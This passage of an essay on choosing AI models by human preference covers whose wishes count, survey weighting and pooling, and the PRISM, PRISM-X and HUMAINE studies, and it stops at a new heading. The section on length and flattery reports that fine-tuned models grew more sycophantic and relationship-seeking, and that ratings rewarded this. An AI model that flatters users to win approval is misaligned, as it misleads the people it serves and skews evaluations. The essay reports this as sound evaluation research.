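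The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied to examples like this that real malice is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering it causes. But each of the sixty neighbours feels only mild pleasure, and with enough neighbours, the total will still outweigh one small family's suffering.

John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, would not count the pleasure. He excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice because he thought our duties to other people come from general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi excludes only the hostile preferences and still counts the person's other interests. A man who can't sleep because of his neighbour's music has a claim to quiet, even if he would also like to see her humiliated. The library should count his interest in sleeping but not his satisfaction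 at her distress.

Wishes to impose a view on others are harder to deal with. A visitor might not want to read about contraception herself, and might also want the assistant to refuse to discuss it with anybody. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the first a personal preference and the second an external preference, meaning one about what other people should have, and he would count only the first. Otherwise, he argued, a person's chances would depend on how much others respect or like his way of life, as well as on what they need for themselves. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, answered that ignoring someone's external preferences undercounts that person and so fails to treat her as an equal.

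Dworkin's rule also excludes preferences that come from kindness. A visitor who votes for the interpreter because the old man upstairs speaks only Somali has an external preference. Whether the librarians should discard her vote depends on whether they included him in the population. If they did, his welfare is already in the sum, and her vote would count his interest twice. If they didn't, votes like hers are the only way his interest is counted, and discarding them would make the evaluation worse.

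Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, defends cleaning up preferences before adding them together. He compares an *output filter*, which lets every preference in but bars certain results, as legal rights do, with an *input filter*, which excludes certain preferences from the count. If the library used an output filter to rule out any assistant that writes threats, spiteful visitors could still sway the choice among the remaining assistants towards whichever one comes closest to a threat. Goodin adds that counting a degrading wish shows disrespect to its target, even if it has no effect on the outcome.

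He also looks for reasons that the people concerned could accept as their own. One is mutual restraint, in which each person agrees not to meddle if others do the same. Another is that people have preferences about their preferences. Someone who dictates a vicious letter at midnight may regret in the morning that he wanted to send it. In that case, ignoring what he wanted at midnight respects his own judgment.

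The strongest objection to excluding some preferences is that it gives power to whoever decides which ones to exclude. Baum points out that excluding antisocial people requires somebody to define them, and that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the ability to "correct" people's feedback could be used to remove feedback that is merely inconvenient. An evaluator who may overrule uninformed choices can already dismiss preferences she dislikes, and each further category of excluded preferences gives her another excuse. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, would add "spurious" preferences, such as tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable.

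Motives are also hard to infer from votes. A tenant who has written politely four times about the mould in her child's bedroom may now want the most threatening letter she can get. Her votes would look just like those of someone who enjoys frightening people. A filter that treated angry requests as malicious would favour landlords over tenants and, more generally, people who can wait.

An evaluator therefore has reason to keep exclusions narrow. When the library measures welfare, it can leave out satisfaction at another person's harm without guessing the motive behind each vote. It can also set public limits on what an assistant may write, which anyone can check by reading the letters, and accept that some votes will still reflect spite. If it discards any votes, it should state the rule in advance and publish the result with and without them.

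### Being counted and having a vote

Counting someone's welfare and giving her power over the decision need separate arguments. A baby's interests count although nobody would ask it to choose an assistant, and a juror has a vote although the case doesn't affect her own interests. Valentini (2024) makes a related point about democracy in *Who Should Decide?*. She argues that the all-affected principle and its main rivals fail as general rules for assigning the right to decide, but often identify things that matter to *how* a decision should be made. On that view, the neighbours' losses give the library a reason to weigh them properly, but don't by themselves entitle the neighbours to a vote.

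Still, people without power have to trust others to weigh their interests, and that trust has often been misplaced. Representatives can reduce the problem. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people might elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust, and that others may need to speak for small children and animals. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius mentions proxies for future generations, who will live with decisions but can't take part in them. Choosing the proxy is another decision about standing. In the family quarrel, neither parent is an obvious choice to speak for the children, so a school counsellor might do it better.

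How much say each person should have depends on why the library is asking. Baum separates the idea that people deserve a say in what affects them from the idea that asking many people produces better answers. The first supports an equal say, while the second allows unequal weights but needs some independent standard of what a better answer is. Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving more weight to more experienced evaluators. Someone who has settled neighbour disputes for twenty years probably knows better than most visitors which letters calm people down. Her opinion on that deserves extra weight, but her experience doesn't make her own interest in peace and quiet count for more than theirs.

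### A company, a public buyer or a citizens' panel

If nobody else decides whose interests count, the company that builds the assistant will already have done so by choosing whom to ask for ratings. The company knows the product best and, unlike a library, can change it. But someone who receives a letter written with the assistant is not the company's customer and can't punish it by leaving. The company can also use prices and advertising to influence who its users are, and so change the population whose approval it reports. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people may manipulate a system that follows society's values, even by changing the society it consults. He calls for ethics to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, and for governance to enforce the distinction.

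A public buyer such as the library answers to a council, which answers to residents whether or not they use the assistant. The library therefore has a reason to care about the 20 people who are kept out and the 40 who receive letters. But the council answers only to residents of the town, and some letters go to people outside it. Fung and Gray describe people whose interests are deeply affected by a decision but who cannot influence it democratically because they live outside the state that makes it. A neighbour across the town line is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Librarians who must defend their budget with visitor numbers may also be tempted to choose whatever is popular.

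A citizens' panel, a small group of residents chosen to reflect the population, has time to hear from the neighbours and from someone who speaks for the children. Goodin argues that making decisions together forces people to launder their preferences to some extent. Panel members would find it awkward to tell the others that they want the advocate because it frightens the woman next door. Baum is less confident about deliberation, since groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. Whoever convenes the panel also influences its decision by choosing the question and the witnesses.

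The library could have a panel decide, before the trial begins, who counts, who speaks for people who can't take part, and which wishes to leave out. The librarians would then measure how people fare, choose the assistant, and answer to the council for the result. They could depart from the panel's decisions as long as they said so publicly and showed which assistant would have won under those decisions.

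## Choosing whom to ask and estimating results for subgroups

Suppose the panel decides that every adult in the town counts. The library can't ask all of them which assistant they prefer, so it must ask some and draw conclusions about the rest. The easiest way is to put up a notice by the computers and rely on volunteers, much as Arena does online. Most volunteers would be regular visitors who enjoy trying new programs. The notice would not reach the blind visitor who gave up on the voice feature.

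AI companies have sometimes relied on very small groups. In a comparison of raters across several early studies of preference fine-tuning, Kirk and colleagues list demographic details for 19 raters from the study by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. Of these, 44% were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and none were 65 or over. They may have judged well, but nobody chose them to represent the people who would later use the product.

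### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to find out how much it matters who gives the ratings. In November and December 2023, they paid 1,500 people in 38 countries £9 an hour to fill in a survey about themselves and then talk with 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two on topics that reflected the person's values, and two on topics that were controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

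For the United States and Britain, the researchers wanted samples that resembled the adult population. They recruited 386 people in the US and 341 in Britain, again through Prolific, which offered samples matched to a simplified census on age, ethnicity and gender. The match was imperfect, partly because Prolific gives places that take too long to fill, as those for people over 65 often do, to other groups. Prolific also matches each characteristic separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of Black participants but too few Black women.

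Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this by resampling the participants to fit the census more closely. This left only 230 Americans and 243 Britons, and some groups were still about 7 percentage points too large or too small. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American sample had too many white people. A closer match would have required removing more participants, and a smaller sample is less reliable on everything the census categories don't cover.

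The order in which PRISM ranked its 21 models is now only of historical interest, because companies have replaced nearly all of those models and the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words. It is still useful to know how easily the rankings changed with the people sampled. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 people at random, almost any of the ten leading models could do well. Palm 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans, though all the eligible Africans on Prolific lived in South Africa.

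Rankings also depended on what people talked about. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could choose any topic, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and women talked about gender more than men did. The choice of whom to ask therefore partly determines the tasks on which people compare the assistants. If the library recruits only students, it will learn little about how well the assistants help with benefit claims.

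### Who picks the assistant and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group's ratings decide which model everybody gets. They let a group pick its favourite among the existing 21 models. Training a new model on each group's ratings would have been ideal, but choosing among existing models takes fewer resources and is closer to the library's problem.

The researchers chose the group in seven ways. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a whole national sample. The other three drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. In each draw, the model with the highest average rating won. The researchers then supposed that four populations had to use that model: the whole national sample, everyone who wasn't a man, everyone who wasn't white, and everyone under 45. They scored the winner by each population's average rating of it.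 In a second version, they picked and scored models by how often people preferred their replies to an opening message over the other replies.

The researchers repeated the draws many times to get a range of results for each method. They called one method better only if, for every possible score, it was no more likely than the other to score that low or lower. This is a demanding test of consistency, but a method can pass it with only a small advantage.

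Small groups picked worse models. In a group of ten, only about six people would have rated any given model, so one person's high rating could put a mediocre model first. Groups drawn from a single category also tended to pick models that served people outside it less well. For example, 100 men made worse choices for the whole American sample than 100 people drawn from everyone.

More surprisingly, a group of 100 white Americans did at least as well for the American sample as a whole as 100 people drawn from everyone, but people who weren't white ended up with models they liked less. The paper doesn't explain why, though simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. In a town where 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, suppose the majority rates one assistant 72 and the minority rates it 50, for an average of 67.6. Both groups rate a second assistant 66. A sample drawn only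 from the majority will nearly always pick the first assistant. A mixed sample will sometimes pick the second by chance, and so will do slightly worse on average. Leaving the minority out of the sample therefore improves the town's average, even though the minority loses 16 points whenever the first assistant is chosen over the second.

No model was close to being everyone's first choice. Americans chose their most popular model in 45% of the opening rounds where it appeared, well above the 25% expected from picking at random among the usual four replies. This figure doesn't show how much the people who preferred another reply would have minded getting the favourite instead. Whether a population needs one assistant or several also depends on how people's judgments are combined.

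These "welfare" scores come from the same ratings and choices used to pick the model, so the experiment tests how the result depends on who is asked, not whether highly rated models benefit people. A model that won by flattering its users would also get a high welfare score. One finding is partly to be expected from the design, because a large enough sample of any population will tend to pick the model that the population rates highest. The results on how poorly ten people choose and what happens to those left out are more informative.

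The results also call for caution because the same participants supplied the ratings for both stages, and the groups were small enough that some differences may be due to who happened to be sampled. Men and women may have liked different models because they wanted different things from the same conversation or because they had different conversations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Still, the broad pattern held in Britain and when the researchers estimated the ratings people would have given to models they never saw.

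### HUMAINE and the age gap

PRISM had only 230 people in a national sample, too few to show much about subgroups such as Americans over 55. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people for HUMAINE, their comparison of 28 models in Britain and the US. They divided the participants into 22 overlapping groups, or *strata*: three age bands in each country, four ethnic groups in each, three political affiliations in the US and five in Britain. Each group had its own tournament, with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A computer paired models whose contest looked hardest to predict, because close contests provide more information than expected wins.

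A person who belonged to several groups could take part in more than one tournament. For example, a young Hispanic Democrat could enter three. The researchers therefore analysed all the votes together to estimate how much of her preference was associated with her age, her ethnicity or her politics.

Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the true favourite. It also led among the older groups in both countries, but not among young Americans. Age could therefore change which model a buyer should choose, at least for a service used mainly by the young. Further down the list, many models were too close to separate, and a shift of two or three places there may make almost no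 practical difference.

People aged 55 and over also declared slightly more ties than those under 35 (12.5% of comparisons against 9.7%). When asked only which model had done the task better, the older group declared ties 39% of the time and the younger group 32%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have different ideas of what an assistant is for. They may also have brought requests that both models handled equally well.

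Prolific, the authors' employer, sells access to research participants and would benefit if AI companies decided they needed more demographic data. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, and the data are public, so others can check the analysis. But PRISM also recruited through Prolific. If people who sign up there differ from the general public, both studies will share the resulting error, so agreement between their results doesn't rule it out.

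The published ranking went out of date quickly. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing up from 16%* reported that Google's next major model had come first in three of HUMAINE's four specific categories. The 69% is how often Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for trust, ethics and safety across demographic groups, not the share of people who trusted it. Because most comparisons on that question had ended in ties in the original study, a model could come first with a minority of votes.

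By 10 July 2026 the HUMAINE leaderboard had grown to 54 models. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that three Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked well ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models, which entered at 27th, 36th and 38th. A new model had about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to show its general level but not its exact rank. Subgroup results are even less precise. If every comparison counts towards one age group, one ethnic group and one political group, 1,100 comparisons across 22 groups average about 150 per group. A library that sees young Americans favouring a model released the day before should wait for more comparisons.

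### Preferences that no candidate satisfies

Both studies asked people to choose among replies that existing models had written. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) questioned whether those replies differ enough to show what people want. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes language models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race.

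Participants read everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or help with writing, in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers selected two replies that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced, and the fourth was a Meta model's ordinary answer. Most sets of replies drew on two contrasts from research on world values. One is reason and social change versus religion and tradition, and the other is personal freedom versus economic and physical security. To someone grieving, for example, one reply might mention the support of faith and another the time that healing takes.

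In every country, people's choices varied widely on both contrasts. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another AI model judge which values the answers expressed. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. Even counting everyone who scored at or above the lowest model score on each contrast, the models' range covered only 41% of people. The AI judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, so some scores will be wrong, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

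The survey can't show that 59% of people would be unhappy with today's chatbots. Participants chose among carefully selected replies rather than using rival assistants, and the main analysis left out the times when they picked the Meta model's ordinary answer. Someone may also prefer a religious reply when she is grieving but care much more that the assistant gets her bus times right. The finding matters for the library because even a perfectly representative sample can only reveal preferences among the candidates on offer. If all three assistants answer a grieving visitor in the same secular tone, religious visitors will choose among them for other reasons, and the librarians may conclude that religion makes no difference. They could check by including a reply written to suit those visitors, even if no assistant on the market would produce it.

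### Weighting a sample to match the town

Samples rarely match the population, even when an evaluator tries hard. Suppose the library is choosing between assistants A and B and asks 200 people which they prefer. Young people respond more readily than older people.

| Age | Share of the town | People asked | Prefer A | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 30% | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 35–54 | 30% | 80 | 40 | 50% |
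| 55 and over | 40% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 112 | 56% |

A seems to win with 56%. But half the people asked are under 35, and in the town only 30% of adults are. *Census weighting* corrects for this by giving each group the influence that its share of the population warrants. The librarians first work out the percentage preferring A in each group, then multiply it by that group's share of the town, and add the results:

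0.3 × 65% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 35% = 48.5%

After weighting, B is narrowly ahead. The librarians would get the same answer by weighting each respondent by their group's share of the town divided by its share of the sample. Each respondent under 35 would count as 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 of a person, and each aged 55 or over as 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 people.

The weights are so large that if one of the 20 older people had voted for A instead of B, the weighted figure would have risen to 50.5% and A would have won. The usual margin of error, which covers the true figure in about 95% of such surveys, is 9 points either way. It is better to recruit more older people than to give extra weight to the few who took part. If the library had recruited the same total number of people in the town's proportions, 60, 60 and 80, the margin would have been about 7 points.

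Kirk and colleagues instead trimmed their samples to resemble the census. Trimming keeps any one respondent from counting as four, but it discards answers already collected. Because the library surveyed only 20 older people, it would have to cut its survey to 50 people to match the town.

Weighting assumes that the people who answered resemble the others in their group. The 20 older people in the example are presumably those who visit the library and are comfortable with computers. Multiplying their votes by four gives older people more weight, but it adds no information about pensioners who have never used a chatbot. Weighting also doesn't resolve the ethical question, because a group that makes up 2% of the town will have 2% of the influence on the average, however badly the chosen assistant serves it. The library therefore needs separate results for each group.

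### Partial pooling

Results for small groups are unreliable. If 35% of 20 older people preferred A, a different sample of 20 could easily have given 20% or 50%. If the library took every group's figure at face value, its smallest groups would tend to produce its most extreme findings by chance. Using one figure for everybody would avoid this but hide real disagreement. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which the analyst moves each group's result towards the average of all the groups, moving the results of small groups furthest.

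One simple way to do this is to add imaginary votes. The average of the three percentages is 50%, so the librarians add 20 votes to each group, split evenly between A and B. In the older group, A then has 7 real votes and 10 imaginary ones out of 40, or 42.5%. In the youngest group, A has 65 real votes and 10 imaginary ones out of 120, or 62.5%. The older group's estimate moves by 7.5 points and the youngest group's by 2.5, because the older group has only 20 real votes and the youngest has 100.

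| Share preferring A | Real votes only | 5 votes added | 20 votes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 65% | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| 35–54 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55 and over | 35% | 38% | 42.5% |
| Whole town, weighted | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.8% |

How many votes to add depends on how much groups usually differ. Adding twenty suits a belief that a group typically lies about 11 percentage points from the average, and adding five suits a belief that it typically lies about 22 points away. The larger the real differences, the less reason there is to adjust a group's result. In this invented survey, B leads with five added votes and A leads with twenty. Because the winner depends on this choice, the town is best described as close to evenly split, and the library needs to hear from more older people.

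With many assistants and many groups, the analyst can estimate from the votes how much groups differ instead of guessing. Petrova and colleagues did so using an extended Bradley–Terry model, which also allows for ties. It gives each assistant a general score and then adjusts it for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics:

score for this voter = general score + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

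Dividing by √3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on about the same scale as a single adjustment. If older people like an assistant less than others do, its age adjustment for them will be negative. The model shrinks all the adjustments towards zero, and shrinks them more when votes differ little between groups. To get a score for the whole population, the researchers averaged each set of adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, just as the library averaged its three percentages.

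They started by assuming that groups hardly differ. Before any votes came in, the typical adjustment in the model was about 0.08, which by itself would change an even contest into one of roughly 52 to 48, ignoring ties. The age differences are more convincing because they appeared despite that assumption. But the assumption could also hide a real difference in a group with few votes, by moving its members' scores towards those of people with different tastes. An evaluator who uses partial pooling should therefore publish the unpooled figures beside the pooled ones, with the number of people each figure is based on.

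### When people belong to several groups

HUMAINE's formula also assumes that its adjustments for traits such as age and politics add up, so that being over 55 changes a Labour voter's score for an assistant by the same amount as a Conservative's. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using how often people declared ties. In the US, the effects of age and politics roughly added up, and the interaction between them accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates. In Britain, the interaction between politics and ethnicity accounted for about half.

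Part of that may be chance, since only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK. The check also does not directly measure which assistant people preferred, because two groups can tie equally often and still have opposite favourites.

Subdividing the sample quickly leaves few people in each group. When the researchers combined age, ethnicity and politics, 47% of the resulting cells had fewer than 100 observations. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues calculated an expected count of 0.83 for Black women aged 18 to 24, and they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Weighting can't help with an empty cell, because there is nobody in it to count more heavily. Partial pooling can produce an estimate for that cell, but only from other people's data. If the library cares about a particular combination, it has to recruit for it from the start.

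### Whom the panels miss

A librarian might start with an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take paid surveys. Panels are quick and cheap, and reach many people who would never respond to a notice in a library. But they contain few of the people she may worry about most. Only 7% of PRISM's participants were 65 or older, about 59% had a university degree, and 84% had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. Some said they used chatbots when taking part in online studies.

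Panel members also have less at stake than someone who needs the answer. A person who is paid the same whichever assistant she picks may invent a question about travel and judge the reply by how pleasant it is to read. HUMAINE used an AI model to detect careless messages, and the researchers removed fewer than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings. This screening removes people who aren't trying, but even a careful participant who will never take the trip has no reason to check whether the suggested train runs on Sundays.

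Language requirements also exclude people. PRISM accepted only fluent English speakers, and its recruitment rules required people to live in the country where they were born, to avoid filling the sample with expatriates. About 12% of participants turned out not to meet the birthplace condition, and the researchers kept them, but the Somali speaker at the library would have met neither condition. Zhang and colleagues did much better by surveying people in four languages besides English, though people in India could choose only Hindi or English, which leaves out those who read only Tamil or Bengali. To include such people, an evaluator must translate the questions and test the assistant in their language, and should find interviewers who can explain the task.

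The usual demographic labels can also miss important differences between people. Age and ethnicity don't show whether someone is blind, reads with difficulty, is lonely, or will lose her home if a form goes in late. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they left out education and economic status. Even where labels predict something, they leave much unexplained. Kirk and colleagues found groups of people who had asked models practically the same question, such as whether God exists, but disagreed about the answers. If the library found that men and women like the same assistant, it still wouldn't know how well that assistant suits people who use a screen reader.

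The library can instead define its groups by what people need. It might recruit 60 screen-reader users through a local charity, along with 400 other residents, and ask everyone to compare the assistants on a task they have to do. If screen-reader users make up 2% of the town, they would be 13% of this sample, so each would get a weight of about 0.15 in the overall average. The separate result for these 60 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. A random sample of 460 residents would include only about nine screen-reader users, and the margin would be over 30 points.

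Even that sample would contain only people who use the assistants. In PRISM and HUMAINE, participants judged replies to their own messages, and nobody judged a letter that someone else had sent them. The library could show residents letters that the candidates wrote about an invented dispute over a fence and ask which they would rather receive. It would need to ask the two sides separately, because the person who wants the fence moved and the person who owns it may well prefer different letters.

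## Collecting ratings and votes

Once the library has recruited its 60 screen-reader users and 400 other residents, it must decide what to ask them. Each of the usual question formats misses some information that another would collect.

| Format | What the visitor does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Marks how important accuracy or friendliness is to her | Which assistant has those qualities |
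| Rating | Places each assistant on a scale from 0 to 100 | A standard that all visitors share |
| Pairwise vote | Picks the better of two assistants | How much better it is |
| Ranking | Puts all the candidates in order | How far apart they are |
| Stated price | Names the most she would pay | Whether a low bid means little interest or little money |

Asking a visitor to rank four assistants yields six pairwise comparisons instead of the one from a single vote, but it may force her to order two assistants she can't tell apart.

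Ratings allow equal marks, but differences between marks are hard to interpret. Suppose one visitor gives assistant A 90 and assistant B 20, while two others each give A 60 and B 70. A has the higher average, 70 against 53, although two of the three visitors prefer B. The first visitor may feel much more strongly than the others, or she may just use more of the scale. The librarians could rescale each visitor's marks to the same average and spread, but this would also remove any real differences in strength of feeling, which the ratings were meant to capture.

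Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers on PRISM's slider so that participants wouldn't anchor on earlier scores. They acknowledged that a slider takes more thought than a vote, which makes each person's answers less consistent.

Economists have a procedure that encourages people to state truthfully the most they would pay. A visitor names that amount as her bid, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price, and otherwise she gets nothing. If a week's use is worth $3 to her, bidding $5 could force her to buy at $4, and bidding $1 could make her miss a chance to buy at $2. PRISM-X used this procedure with bids from $0 to $10, but the purchase was hypothetical, so people lost no money if they bid carelessly.

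### What people call important and what they credit

Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, they rated how important it was for an assistant to be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite model had done on each of these qualities, and then how much each had mattered in choosing it. Kirk and colleagues found that these two later sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, but only weakly with the initial survey. Someone who says in the survey that creativity hardly matters may therefore still credit a reply for being creative.

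Some of this has innocent explanations. The near-unanimous survey answers on factuality, fluency and helpfulness varied too little to predict much. An assistant has no chance to be creative when asked about train times. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation. The strong correlation between the later marks is not very informative either, since someone who likes a reply may mark it highly on everything.

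People in the survey did differ on whether an assistant should reflect their own values. Their answers averaged 54 out of 100 and spread widely on both sides. A library could use this question to learn whether its visitors disagree about how an assistant should behave, but it couldn't use the answers to predict which assistant they will like.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, for the PRISM-X experiment. They could train models on the ratings these people had given in 2023 and find out whether the same people liked the resulting models.

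Each participant compared four models. The first was a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, with no further training. The second was the same model after preference fine-tuning on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the same training but also learned a short code for each participant, which adjusted its replies to that person's tastes. The fourth had no further training but received a written description of the participant. For half the participants, the fourth model was a larger Llama.

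Participants went through the procedure four times, once for each of PRISM's three kinds of topic and once to talk about their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed one message, saw four replies side by side under labels such as "Model A", and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them and naming a price for each. The researchers shuffled the models' positions and gave them new labels for each topic.

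| | Personalised training | Pooled training | Original model | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating, compared with the original | +5.8 points | +4.3 points | – | −3.6 points |
| Weekly price, compared with the original | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

All three measures put the models in the same order, but the same person often gave different answers in different formats. When the researchers turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant had given for the same four conversations, the favourite matched only 68.8% of the time. On average, the measures agreed on a person's top model for a given topic 65% of the time. Agreement was highest between ratings and prices, at 72.3%.

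Much of this inconsistency probably comes from visitors who find two assistants almost equally good, since a slip of the slider can change which one they rate higher. Such slips mostly cancel out across hundreds of people, which is why the formats could disagree about individuals and still agree about the group. The library can therefore use any of these formats to find the most popular assistant, provided the lead is large enough, but it shouldn't use one rating to decide which assistant suits a particular visitor.

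The formats can also all give the wrong model the best result, because a warm tone that makes a poor answer seem helpful can raise its rating, ranking and price.

The stated measures agreed much less with what participants did. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each person wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much the person wrote to each. The top model by these signals matched the top model by the stated measures only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. People rated the model with pooled training higher than the original but wrote no more to it. A participant may write more to an assistant because she enjoys it or because it keeps misunderstanding her, so the amount she writes is an ambiguous sign of preference.

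Personalised training added little to pooled training. It raised ratings by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but neither approach was reliably ahead in the final rankings. Training on people who want contradictory things didn't produce a model that suited nobody very well. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that the pooled model may also have learned what people tend to want when they ask certain kinds of question. This is encouraging for a library that will install one assistant, although the result comes from one small model and from people who may have discussed the same topics as in their earlier conversations.

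Participants' general wishes had changed little in two years, even though the share using language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When the researchers showed participants their 2023 descriptions of how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but those who edited their descriptions mostly made small changes.

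### Length, flattery and warmth

In PRISM-X, the fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the one with a written description. Each extra 100 characters, or about 17 words, multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a first reply by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues used first replies to measure this effect because people may draw longer replies from a model later in a conversation by talking to it more.

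By a rough calculation at that rate, the 49 extra characters in the two fine-tuned models' replies would multiply their odds of being picked over the original by about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.31 for pooled training and 1.46 for personalised training. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage of pooled training shrank sharply, while personalised training kept a clear lead. Length itself may not have caused all of the advantage that the adjustment removed, since a longer reply can also contain more useful advice.

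The researchers then had another AI model score the replies from 1 to 10 for *specificity* (concrete advice instead of platitudes), sycophancy, and *relationship-seeking* (acting like a friend instead of a tool). They estimated how ratings varied with each trait while holding the other traits and reply length constant.

| Trait | Change in rating for each extra point of the trait | How much fine-tuning raised the trait | The two multiplied |
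|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +4.9 | +0.46 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +2.3 | +0.50 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +1.1 | +0.63 | 0.7 |

The last column gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' ratings, if the associations are causal. Specificity contributed most, which is reassuring because concrete advice is usually better. But sycophancy and relationship-seeking together contributed almost as much, and a library that chose by ratings would reward them too, despite the long-term harm they may do. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

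Participants' enjoyment may partly explain these associations. In the human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to make the other side's next message more sycophantic. A participant who was already enjoying the conversation could therefore have led the model to flatter her, and would have rated it highly even without the flattery. An experiment that gave people the same advice with and without flattery would show whether the flattery itself raises ratings.

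An analyst who wants to know how assistants would compare if they wrote replies of equal length can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score a − score b + w × extra length of a's reply)))

The computer estimates w and the scores together from all the votes. Suppose assistant A wins 60% of its votes against B, but its replies are 100 characters longer. If length mattered as much as it did for first replies in PRISM-X, we would expect A to win only about 49% of the votes with replies of equal length. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the leaderboard, introduced an adjustment for length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items.

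The adjustment treats length as having no value of its own. That may be wrong when a visitor needs all nine steps for a benefit claim and only one assistant lists them. The effect of style also varies with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site went back to unadjusted scores for its web-search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. An evaluator should publish both adjusted and unadjusted scores, and investigate further if they produce different winners.

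### Simulated visitors

Recruiting 460 people is expensive, so the library might consider using a language model to simulate its visitors' judgments. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and wishes for AI behaviour, and asking it to judge the four models as that person would.

GPT-4o correctly picked a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations in their place. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. The simulations reproduced the overall popularity of the models almost perfectly, which is a fairly easy test with only four models to order, although the version that read real conversations swapped the top two.

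The simulated users also behaved unlike people. The version that held its own conversations ranked the first-listed model top 44.9% of the time and the last-listed model top only 7.2% of the time. It preferred safe debate topics such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. Simulated users flattered the models far more than people did, yet the models became less sycophantic in response. A simulation could therefore miss how flattery builds up between a real user and an assistant.

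GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers used a simple method, so better simulators may be more accurate. Arena has trained a model on millions of its own votes to predict how people will vote on new assistants. For models released after the end of April 2026, Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between the predicted ranking and the ranking from live votes. A library could use such a ranking to cut a long list of candidates to three. It would still need to ask its screen-reader users, because predictions of what the average Arena voter likes reveal very little about their preferences. Such a model will also reward length and flattery wherever voters do.

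### When companies compete for votes

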